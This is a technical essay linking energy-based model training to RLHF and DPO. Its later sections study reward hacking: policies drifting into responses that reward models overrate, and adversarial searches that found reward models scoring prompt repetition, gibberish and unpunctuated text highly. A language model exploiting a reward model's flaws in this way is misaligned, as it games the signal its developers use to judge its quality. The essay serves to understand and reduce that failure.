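# What two decades of energy-based model training reveal about preference-optimized language models

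## How energy-based training and preference training share one equation

An energy-based model (EBM) is a statistical model that assigns every possible output, such as an image or a sentence, a number called its energy. Outputs with lower energy have higher probability. Boltzmann machines, networks of on-off units that date from the 1980s, are EBMs. So are logistic regression and many newer models, as Dai and Du show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial that treats most of machine learning in these terms.

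Training an EBM requires lowering the energy of the training data and raising the energy of something else, since the network could otherwise lower the energy of everything at once. The standard method raises the energy of samples from the model itself, which are slow to produce and usually inexact. In 2002, Geoffrey Hinton published contrastive divergence, an approximation that needs less computation, and researchers have since documented at length what goes wrong when the samples are poor.

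Preference training came later, from a different line of research. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on human comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods make some responses more probable and others less. The mathematics is close to that of EBMs and in one place identical, and how much of the experience with EBMs applies to preference training depends on where the two differ.

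### Energy, partition function and the two terms of the gradient

Write y for an output, θ for the adjustable parameters of a network, and E_θ(y) for the energy that the network computes. The EBM has the probabilities

p_θ(y) = exp(−E_θ(y)) / Z_θ, with Z_θ = Σ exp(−E_θ(y′)) over all outputs y′.

Z_θ is the partition function, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three outputs have energies 0, 1 and 2. Their values of exp(−energy) are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These sum to Z_θ = 1.503, and dividing each by Z_θ gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three energies changes Z_θ but not the probabilities, because they depend only on differences in energy.

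The sum Z is easy to compute for three outputs but infeasible for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and Z includes a term for each one.

Maximum likelihood training adjusts θ to make the training data as probable as possible under the model. The log-probability of one output is −E_θ(y) − log Z_θ, and the obstacle is the part with Z. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, work out its gradient line by line. In short:

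∇log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) · Σ exp(−E_θ(y)) · (−∇E_θ(y)) = −Σ p_θ(y) · ∇E_θ(y).

The factor exp(−E_θ(y))/Z_θ is the model's own probability for y. So the impossible sum has turned into an average over the model's outputs, and samples suffice to estimate an average. With 𝔼 for such averages, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

−𝔼_{y∼data}[∇E_θ(y)] + 𝔼_{y∼p_θ}[∇E_θ(y)].

In a step along this gradient, the positive term lowers the energy of the data and the negative term raises the energy of samples from the model. A negative sample is an output whose energy a training step raises or whose probability it lowers. In the toy model above, suppose the data contain only the output with energy 0 and training can change each of the three energies independently. A step then lowers that output's energy in proportion to 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09. The largest increase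 goes to the wrong output that the model considers most probable. When the model's distribution matches the data's, the two terms cancel and training stops.

Song and Kingma note that a single exact sample from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the negative term. Exact samples are hard to get, however. Dai and Du observe that nearly all methods for training EBMs keep the gradient above but draw the negative samples from a distribution q that takes less computation to sample than p_θ. Where q differs from p_θ, the gradient differs from the maximum likelihood gradient.

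### How EBM training gets its negative samples

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from p_θ without computing Z. A chain starts at some output y, proposes a small random change, and moves to the changed output y′ with probability min(1, exp(E_θ(y) − E_θ(y′))), provided that proposing y′ from y is as likely as proposing y from y′. The rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, so Z cancels. For continuous outputs, a common variant called Langevin dynamics steps downhill on the energy and adds noise. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each output in proportion to its probability under the model. The number of steps needed before the starting point no longer matters is called the mixing time, and it can be enormous when regions of low energy are far apart and separated by a barrier.

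Contrastive divergence shortens the sampling run. In CD-k, each chain starts at a training example and takes k steps, often only one, and its end point becomes the negative sample. This takes little compute, and the samples are plausible from the outset because the chains start at real data, but they also stay near the data. Dai and Du illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional model that has a spurious mode, a region with almost no data to which the model assigns high probability. Chains that start at the data and move a short distance never reach that region, so training never raises its energy. Song and Kingma also warn that truncated chains bias the gradient and can leave the model with an inaccurate representation of the data.

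In persistent contrastive divergence (PCD), each chain continues from its last state after a parameter update, so over many updates it can move far from the data even though it takes only a few steps at a time. But the model also changes with each update, so the chain lags behind the current energy. A later refinement stores many past states in a replay buffer and starts new chains from random entries.

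Noise contrastive estimation (NCE) does without chains. Its negative samples come from a known noise distribution p_n that is easy to sample, and the model learns to tell data from noise. In the ranking version, the trainer hides one data item y_0 among K noise samples y_1, …, y_K, and the model has to pick it out. By Bayes' rule the probability of picking correctly is

P(0) = [exp(−E_θ(y_0))/p_n(y_0)] / Σ_k [exp(−E_θ(y_k))/p_n(y_k)], with k running from 0 to K.

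Every term should include a factor 1/Z_θ, but it cancels because all the terms share it. Training maximizes log P(0). The gradient again has a positive term on y_0 and a negative term, which is now an average over the K + 1 items, each weighted by its share of the sum. Dai and Du say the noise must be able to produce anything the data contain and should resemble the data, because a classifier can identify obvious noise without learning much.

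### Reward models and the optimum of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. Preference training adjusts a model called the policy, π_θ, while keeping it close to a fixed earlier model called the reference model, π_ref.

RLHF usually runs in two stages. The first fits a reward model r(x, y) to human comparisons, on an assumption that goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons: the chance that people prefer response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference in reward,

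P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 means the higher-reward response wins 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means it wins 88 percent. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs. Each step raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a gradient that shrinks as the gap grows. If energy is defined as negative reward, these two changes correspond to the positive and negative terms in energy-based training, and the rejected response is the negative sample.

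In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The objective is to maximize

𝔼_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. A little rearrangement yields the best policy. Collect both parts into one average:

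−β · 𝔼_{y∼π}[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The product inside the second logarithm is a distribution that lacks only its normalizing constant. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum lies at π = π*.

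The optimum of RLHF is an EBM with energy −r(x, y)/β − log π_ref(y|x). Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form follows from the objective, not the algorithm used to optimize it, so it holds for any method that pursues the same objective. The parameter β acts as a temperature. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal odds favor the higher-reward response by 2.7 to one at β = 1 and about 22,000 to one at β = 0.1.

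The formula for the optimal policy π* is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over all responses and sampling from π* would require MCMC. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, therefore describe the reinforcement learning stage as distilling a known EBM that is hard to sample from into a language model that is easy to sample from. Ordinary EBM training updates the energy function and the sampler follows it, whereas the second stage of RLHF keeps the energy function fixed and trains the sampler.

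### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, who use the formula for π* to merge the two stages. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out in the same order, starts by solving that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy reveals the reward up to a constant that depends on the prompt alone. Next, substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in each reward and the subtraction removes it. Here Z cancels, exactly and for every pair. Finally, put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and take the negative logarithm:

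DPO loss = −log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The quantity β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward. It requires no separate reward network, because the policy and the reference model supply the two probabilities. Training typically starts with the policy as a copy of the reference model, so the implicit rewards of both responses start at zero and the loss starts at log 2. Each step then pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes are scaled by β times the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response would have won, so the pairs that these rewards rank wrongly get the largest steps.

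### DPO as noise contrastive estimation

In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short derivation of the same loss from ranking NCE with a single negative sample.

1. Choose the EBM to fit. Let μ(y|x) be a proposal distribution, that is, any source of responses, and set p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) · (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β / Z_θ(x).
2. Treat one response y_0 as data and draw one response y_1 from μ as noise. In ranking NCE each item enters as its unnormalized model probability divided by its noise probability. Here μ cancels, which leaves (π_θ/π_ref)^β, or exp(s(y)) with s(y) for the implicit reward.
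3. The probability of picking out the data item is therefore exp(s(y_0)) / (exp(s(y_0)) + exp(s(y_1))).
4. Divide above and below by exp(s(y_0)). The result is 1/(1 + exp(s(y_1) − s(y_0))), which is σ(s(y_0) − s(y_1)), and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss with y_0 as the chosen and y_1 as the rejected response.

Every step in the derivation is exact. A rejected response in DPO plays the role of a noise sample in NCE, where a single sample stands in for an average over all possible responses. The same algebra applies to reward-model training, with r in place of s. Chen and colleagues then borrow better negative samples from contrastive divergence and test them on preference data. But methods with identical loss functions can still differ, and this identity has two limits.

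One limit concerns what the loss fits. That is p_θ, and p_θ coincides with the policy only when μ = π_ref and β = 1. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that p_θ matches the distribution p_data from which the data items come. Solving for the policy gives

π_θ ∝ π_ref · (p_data/μ)^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common in the data as in the noise gains a factor of about a thousand, relative to the reference model, over one equally common in both. Chen and colleagues do not address this gap when they argue for generating responses online. Their proof that the gradient is unbiased requires the preferred response to come from p_θ, but their algorithm draws several responses from π_θ and keeps the best.

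The other limit is that the preference pairs do not match what NCE assumes. In NCE, one item comes from the data and one from the noise, and the trainer knows which is which because the trainer put them there. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the preferred response is a draw from π*, but their experiments do not supply such draws. In one set-up, various language models produce seven responses per prompt, and the top-ranked one counts as preferred and a lower-ranked one as rejected. In another, the model that training starts from produces six responses, and a larger model picks the preferred one. The best of six draws from that model is not a draw from π*, and the rejected response comes from the same model as the preferred one.

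Suppose a sampler produces responses A and B equally often, and judges prefer A to B nine times in ten. Training on the labelled pairs drives the gap in implicit reward to log 9, or odds of nine to one, because that gap reproduces the judges' choices. If the chosen responses are instead pooled without their pairings, A makes up 70 percent of the pool and B 30 percent, because half of all pairs contain the same response twice. Genuine NCE, with this pool as data and fresh samples from the sampler as noise, would settle at odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to one. The loss function is the same in both cases, but the results differ because pooling discards the information about which responses were compared. The Bradley-Terry assumption, rather than NCE, therefore justifies DPO on ordinary preference data.

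Preference labels are also noisy. In the example, B is the chosen response in one of every ten mixed pairs, whereas in NCE a noise sample is never labeled as data.

Another derivation has the same problem. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, derives both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss from a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. It assumes that chosen responses come from one language model and rejected responses from another. This assumption fits pairs that compare a strong model with a weak one, but not pairs in which a judge ranks two responses from the same model.

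A single step of preference training has the same form as a step of NCE, with positive and negative terms and a dependence on where the negative sample comes from. But preference training lacks NCE's guarantee that the fit converges to the data distribution.

### Where preference training gets its negative samples

The source of negative samples has a large effect on EBM training, so it is a useful way to classify preference training methods. The usual distinction is between on-policy training, which uses responses from the current policy, and off-policy training, which uses responses from an older or different model.

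In on-policy reinforcement learning, responses that fall below a baseline act as negative samples, in place of explicitly rejected responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each response's log-probability moves in proportion to r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − b. The baseline b is typically the average of the first two terms over other responses in the batch, and a response that falls below it becomes less probable. Dai and Du give this estimator for any energy and any learned sampler, and substituting the energy of π* gives RLHF.

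Online DPO keeps the DPO loss, but the current policy generates the pairs and a human or machine judge labels them. A batched version refreshes the pairs only occasionally. Chen and colleagues, for example, split training into three parts and regenerate the data before each.

| Method | What learns | Source of negative samples | Nearest EBM method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | The reward | Rejected responses in a fixed set of labelled pairs | Ranking NCE with fixed noise |
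| On-policy reinforcement learning | The policy, with the reward fixed | The current policy's own responses that score below the baseline | Training a sampler for a fixed energy |
| DPO | The policy, through its implicit reward | Rejected responses in a fixed set, often from an older or different model | Ranking NCE with one fixed-noise sample |
| Online DPO | The policy, through its implicit reward | Rejected responses from the current or a recent policy | Ranking NCE with noise that follows the model |

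Ordinary DPO is unusual because its negative samples stay fixed as the policy changes, whereas even CD-1 moves its own one step toward the current model. However, no EBM method in the table's last column uses a human judge.

### Language models need no chains

The largest difference between the two fields is in sampling. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. At each position the network scores every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) states that because each of these small distributions sums to one, the distribution over whole responses does too. There is therefore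 no global Z to compute. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and 100 positions, normalization requires summing five million terms instead of 10^470.

Sampling is just as direct. Drawing each token in turn, conditioned on the tokens before it, gives an exact sample from the policy. This requires no Markov chain, so there is no mixing time. Next-token training is also exact maximum likelihood, as Dai and Du point out, because the negative term at each position is an average over the vocabulary that the computer can evaluate directly.

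This removes a class of causes, but not as completely as it may seem. A language model can sample exactly from π_θ, but the target π* remains as hard to sample as any EBM. Developers also don't always use the exact sampler. Some of the responses in Chen and colleagues' experiments were sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, which sharpens the distribution so that it no longer matches the policy. A developer who trains on a fixed set of pairs does not use the exact sampler at all, because of its cost rather than because sampling is impossible.

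One may ask whether token-by-token models are EBMs at all. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two classes correspond one to one. Suppose there are four possible two-word responses, AA, AB, BA and BB, and that an EBM gives them the values 1, 1, 6 and 2 for exp(−energy). Z is 10. An autoregressive model can reproduce this distribution if it starts with A with probability 2/10 and with B with probability 8/10, and after B continues with A with probability 6/8. The score for starting with B has to be log 8, the logarithm of everything that can still follow. In general, with s for the text so far, a for the next token and r(s, a) for that token's share of the negative energy, the right score is

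q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ_b exp(q(sa, b)),

where sa is the text with a added and b runs over the tokens that could come after it. For the token that ends a response, q = r. The added logarithm is a partition function for the remainder of the response. Specialists in reinforcement learning know the formula as the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability alone.

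Turning a language model into an EBM this way takes on the order of V·T operations, for vocabulary size V and maximum length T. The opposite conversion takes on the order of V^T, but nobody needs to perform it in practice, because next-token training and maximum likelihood training of an EBM have the same minimum loss, attained by the same distribution. Blondel and colleagues checked this on synthetic models small enough to compute Z exactly. They trained a Transformer that attends only to earlier tokens as the language model and one that attends to the entire response as the EBM. Both converged to the same minimum, and their loss curves stayed close throughout.

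The negative log-probability of a response can always serve as its energy. This is consistent with Dai and Du's statement that one cannot in general recover the underlying EBM from an autoregressive model. A compact energy function, such as one with a few parameters for pairs of neighbouring words, may still be lost, because summing over all possible continuations turns a simple function into a complicated one.

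The correspondence holds for functions that can take any value, but a trained network is more constrained. Its scores must account for every possible continuation, yet it computes them from only the preceding tokens. Blondel and colleagues show that if no score is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε for responses of T tokens. With an error of 0.01 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which rules out very little. Their equivalence result also ignores optimization errors, so it establishes that a language model can be the EBM that preference training aims at but leaves open whether training produces it.

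Whether a failure known from EBMs recurs in preference training depends on three questions: whether the equation is the same, whether the cause is the same, and whether the known remedy helps. A yes to one does not settle the others. The first can be answered with algebra, provided that one checks which distribution the loss fits and how the pairs arise. On the second, probability can pile up in the wrong place because a sampling chain never reached it or because the comparisons included no such responses, and only the latter can happen to a model that has no chain. On the third, longer chains do not apply to a language model, but fresher or better-chosen negative samples do, and an experiment can test whether they help. If they do, that is evidence for a shared cause but not proof, since fresh samples may help for other reasons.

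## Spurious modes and the exploitation of reward models

Short chains that start at the data hardly ever reach a distant spurious mode, so contrastive divergence leaves its energy low. We can calculate how much of the correction to that energy is missing in a model with three states.

### A spurious mode in three states

Suppose the data are split evenly between states A and B and never fall on state C. The model gives A and B a probability of 0.25 each and C a probability of 0.5, so C is a spurious mode. At each step, a chain at A or B moves to C with probability 0.001, and a chain at C moves to A and to B with probability 0.0005 each. This is a valid sampler for the model because the flow from A to C, 0.25 · 0.001, equals the flow back, 0.5 · 0.0005, and the same holds for B.

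The exact negative term puts a weight of 0.5 on C. A chain that starts at the data initially has zero probability of being at C, and each step multiplies the gap between that probability and 0.5 by 0.998. After k steps, the weight on C is therefore 0.5 · (1 − 0.998^k).

| Steps from the data | Weight of the negative term on C | Share of the exact weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 2% |
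| 100 | 0.091 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 86% |
| No limit | 0.5 | 100% |

If training can change the three energies independently, a step along the exact gradient changes them in the proportions −0.25, −0.25 and +0.5. On the same scale, a CD-1 step changes them by −0.0005, −0.0005 and +0.001, so it has the right direction but is 500 times smaller. With 100 chains per update, a CD-1 chain ends at C about once in ten updates, whereas exact sampling would put about 50 chains there in every update. In a real network, sampling noise and differences among training examples easily hide a signal this weak.

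A high energy barrier can also make the crossing much rarer than one in a thousand. At one in a billion, a training run with ten million chain steps has about a 1 percent chance of visiting C even once, so C most likely keeps its probability until training ends.

### Early warnings and mode-assisted training

*Contrastive Topographic Models* (Osindero, 2004), a doctoral thesis on models of the visual cortex, described the problem under the heading "Unnoticed Empty Modes" two years after Hinton published contrastive divergence. It suggested mixing in occasional updates from very long chains that start from a broad distribution instead of the data. It also suggested comparing the energies of the data, after training, with those reached by a long and thorough sampling run.

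Osindero nevertheless thought that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, was enough to prevent trouble in practice. In one experiment in the thesis, which separated 16 mixed music recordings, training with brief sampling did as well as training with samples from the model's true distribution. This seems to support Osindero's optimism, but the energy function in that experiment is convex, so it has a single valley and no spurious mode can form. The experiment shows that brief sampling can be good enough under that condition.

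Images are harder because varied data tend to produce a model with many separate modes. In *Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2017) therefore started each chain from a training image shrunk to a single pixel, rather than from the image itself. They then sampled at successively finer resolutions up to 64 by 64 pixels, with 30 steps of Langevin dynamics at each. Their method outperformed both ordinary and persistent contrastive divergence.

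Another approach is to search for the spurious mode directly. *Mode-Assisted Unsupervised Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Manukian, Pei and colleagues, 2020) does this for Boltzmann machines with one visible layer, one hidden layer and connections only between the layers. Most updates use ordinary contrastive divergence. In the others, a solver looks for the lowest-energy state of the whole model, and that state becomes the negative sample. In the three-state example, the solver would return C, and the negative term would give C a weight of 1 instead of 0.001.

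These special updates are almost absent at the start of training, reach half their maximum frequency 30 percent of the way through, and level off at 5 or 10 percent of all updates. Manukian and colleagues use few of them early because contrastive divergence works reasonably well while the model is still nearly uniform and mainly has to learn where the data are.

The table gives the reported log-likelihoods, where higher is better. Parallel tempering, one of the competing methods, runs several chains at different temperatures and lets them exchange states.

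| Training method | Shifting bar | Bars and stripes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | −20.42 | −61.08 | −152.42 |
| PCD-1 | −21.71 | −57.01 | −140.43 |
| Parallel tempering | −20.57 | −51.99 | −142.00 |
| Mode-assisted | −19.85 | −50.79 | −136.42 |
| Best possible | −19.77 | −41.59 | Unknown |

The first two data sets contain artificial nine-pixel patterns, and their models had only four hidden units. With nine hidden units, mode-assisted training reached −41.82 on bars and stripes, close to the optimum. The solver takes a lot of computation, so in a separate test Manukian and colleagues let contrastive divergence run for 720 steps whenever mode-assisted training called the solver. Mode-assisted training still ended closer to the data and never diverged, while contrastive divergence often did.

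It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing spurious modes. The method lowers the probability of whichever state is currently most probable, and that state may well be a training example. This evens out the probabilities of the training examples, which helps when all patterns are equally common, as in the shifting-bar set. In the bars-and-stripes set, two patterns are twice as common as the others, and the method worked best with fewer mode updates. Finding the most probable state, which is the one with the lowest energy, is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even the digit model had only 16 hidden units.

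### A frozen reward model is an energy with untested regions

The reward model, an energy with the sign reversed, stays frozen during reinforcement learning. The comparisons it was trained on usually come from the starting policy, so they constrain the reward only for the kinds of response that policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this problem as distribution shift, because good predictions on the compared responses do not guarantee good behavior on the responses that the optimized policy produces.

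A very rare kind of response can dominate the optimized policy if the reward model overrates it. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is of some bad kind, and the reward model scores this kind 2 points above everything else. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so it probably includes no example of the bad kind, and nothing in training lowers its reward. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad kind by exp(20), or about 485 million, which raises them from one in a million to about 485 to one in favor. With β = 1, the factor is only 7.4, and the bad kind stays rare.

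The spurious mode in this example already exists when reward-model training ends. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy into it, and the better the optimization works, the more completely the policy shifts. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call reward overoptimization or reward hacking.

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels were too expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those comparisons. When they optimized against each proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined.

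They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref). With two fitted constants a and c, the gold score followed

d · (a − c · log d) for reinforcement learning, and

d · (a − c · d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

The constants differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/c − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2c) for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The constant c, which governs the decline, shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues gave no formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, and *Revisiting scaling laws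 for reward optimization* (2026) takes up that question.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance from the starting policy, without improving the score at any given distance. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. The result makes sense in terms of energy, because the penalty keeps the policy away from a spurious mode without raising the energy there.

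Noise in the proxy can also make a policy's gold score fall short of its proxy score, so a decline in the gold score does not by itself prove that the proxy has a spurious mode. However, Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, then under fairly mild conditions the gold score still rises with the proxy score, though by less. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout those data, the proxy may keep favoring length beyond the point where it improves answers. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve also fits DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model.

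### Each method leaves out half of maximum likelihood

In contrastive divergence, a chain that arrived at the spurious mode would raise its energy at the next update, but the chain does not arrive. In RLHF the policy does arrive, because training drives it there, and no update follows. Dai and Du describe maximum likelihood as a game between an energy and a sampler, which makes the relation between these two failures exact. The game starts from an identity for the partition function,

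log Z_θ = max over q of { 𝔼_{y∼q}[−E_θ(y)] + H(q) }.

Here q is any distribution over outputs and H(q) is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The maximum lies at q = p_θ. Inserting this into the negative log-likelihood turns training into

min over θ, max over q of { 𝔼_{y∼data}[E_θ(y)] − 𝔼_{y∼q}[E_θ(y)] + H(q) }.

The inner step trains the sampler q to match the current energy. The outer step updates the energy with the usual positive and negative terms, and q supplies the negative samples. Now take the energy from RLHF, −r(x, y)/β − log π_ref(y|x), and let the policy be q. The part that depends on q becomes

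(1/β) · (𝔼_{y∼q}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref)),

which is the RLHF objective divided by β. The reinforcement learning stage is thus the inner step of maximum likelihood training, and ordinary RLHF carries it out without ever taking the outer step. Contrastive divergence takes the outer step every time, but with a poor substitute for the inner one.

EBM theory therefore predicts that retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs should help. But the outer step in the game treats every sampler output as a negative sample and balances these against real data, while preference training uses comparisons between responses. If two responses share the same flaw, a judge's choice between them contains no information about that flaw. So fresh responses from the policy are useful only if some pairs contain a flawed response and a sound one, or if the policy's responses still differ in how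 flawed they are.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Gao and colleagues had already calculated what repetition might achieve. Suppose that a developer retrains the reward model k times on fresh comparisons, that the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round, that the distances add up and that a and c stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k) · (a − c · log(d/k)), and the total is

d · (a − c · log d + c · log k).

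The benefit of k rounds over a single round is c · d · log k. This is 0.69 · c · d for two rounds, 1.10 · c · d for three and 1.39 · c · d for four, so each additional round adds less.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of repeating RLHF for four rounds. Following the set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), it used 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy, with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, a new proxy learned from the labels, and the policy trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

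After a single round of training, the gold score collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive there, if the policy restarted from the original model each time, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. The gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained, with the proxy and gold score distributions diverging again in every round once the policy had moved far enough.

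Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from all rounds. Pooling also quadruples the amount of data, which reduces overoptimization anyway, so this result does not settle whether fresh responses matter. A better test is the variant that trains each proxy only on the latest comparisons. It uses the same amount of data as the first round and changes only the source of the responses, and it still improved substantially on the first round. This supports the prediction from EBM theory. Wolf and colleagues did not compare the pooled data with an equal number of comparisons from the original policy, so it is unknown how much fresh responses add to the benefit of having more data.

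Both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so a flaw common to all of that policy's responses would not have been corrected. This may be one reason some overoptimization persisted.

Restarting the policy was essential. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to the policy losing randomness under heavy optimization. A policy that no longer produces varied responses benefits little from a corrected reward. The experiment also provides only limited support for the 2022 formula, which assumes short rounds that each continue from the previous policy. The successful runs restarted the policy, and the runs that continued it used full-length rounds. The diminishing gains are consistent with log k, but also with other explanations.

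### Searching for the bad responses

A developer can train a second policy to look for flaws in a reward model instead of waiting for the first policy to run into them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with two reward models, R₁ and R₂. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversarial policy for a high value of R₁ − λ · R₂, with λ around 10, as long as R₁ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The resulting responses score high under R₁, the target model, and very low under R₂. After filtering, each one becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, with an above-average ordinary response as the chosen one. The search plays the same role as the solver in mode-assisted training.

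The search worked against large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack counts as a success if the reward model scores the adversarial response higher than the alternative but a judge prefers the alternative. With human judges, the attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent against Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79 percent against its 340-billion-parameter model. Each figure is based on about 50 examples. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to some long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation.

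Ordinary RLHF rarely produced responses this bad. In a test with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 1 to 3 percent of its responses were successful attacks, strictly defined as those with an above-average proxy score and an extremely low gold score, compared with 93 to 100 percent for the adversarial policy. Many of the overtrained policy's responses were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. A policy in training thus finds the spurious modes it can easily reach, and the worst ones can go unnoticed, as they do in contrastive divergence.

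Adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs and retraining the reward model from scratch made it harder to attack, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded. In RLHF with the corrected reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one, but its best performance rose only a little. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs, went from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so the correction made little difference on ordinary pairs.

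No person labels the adversarial pairs. The method treats a response as bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it, and Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption against a gold model. Disagreement and gold score had a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so disagreement is informative only when it is large. The search cannot find errors that both reward models share. The procedure also takes about three times the computation of standard RLHF, and using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs are too similar.

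### Energy-based reward models

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small EBM on top of an existing reward model. Their method is a less natural test of the prediction than its name suggests, because the EBM assigns an energy to a pair consisting of a response's internal representation and a possible reward value. They train it by noise contrastive estimation, using as negative samples 768 other reward values drawn at random around the original model's score. To score a new response, the method adjusts the reward in up to 50 steps to lower the energy as far as it can.

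The addition is about 3 percent of the size of the original reward model and leaves that model unchanged. On a benchmark of preference pairs, accuracy rose from 52.1 to 58.1 percent for harmlessness and from 48.6 to 53.0 percent for helpfulness. On RewardBench, the average rose from 55.1 to 56.2 percent, although accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81.0 to 78.2 percent. In reinforcement learning with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked higher and reward hacking began later than with the original reward model or an ensemble of reward models, but reward hacking eventually occurred with every method.

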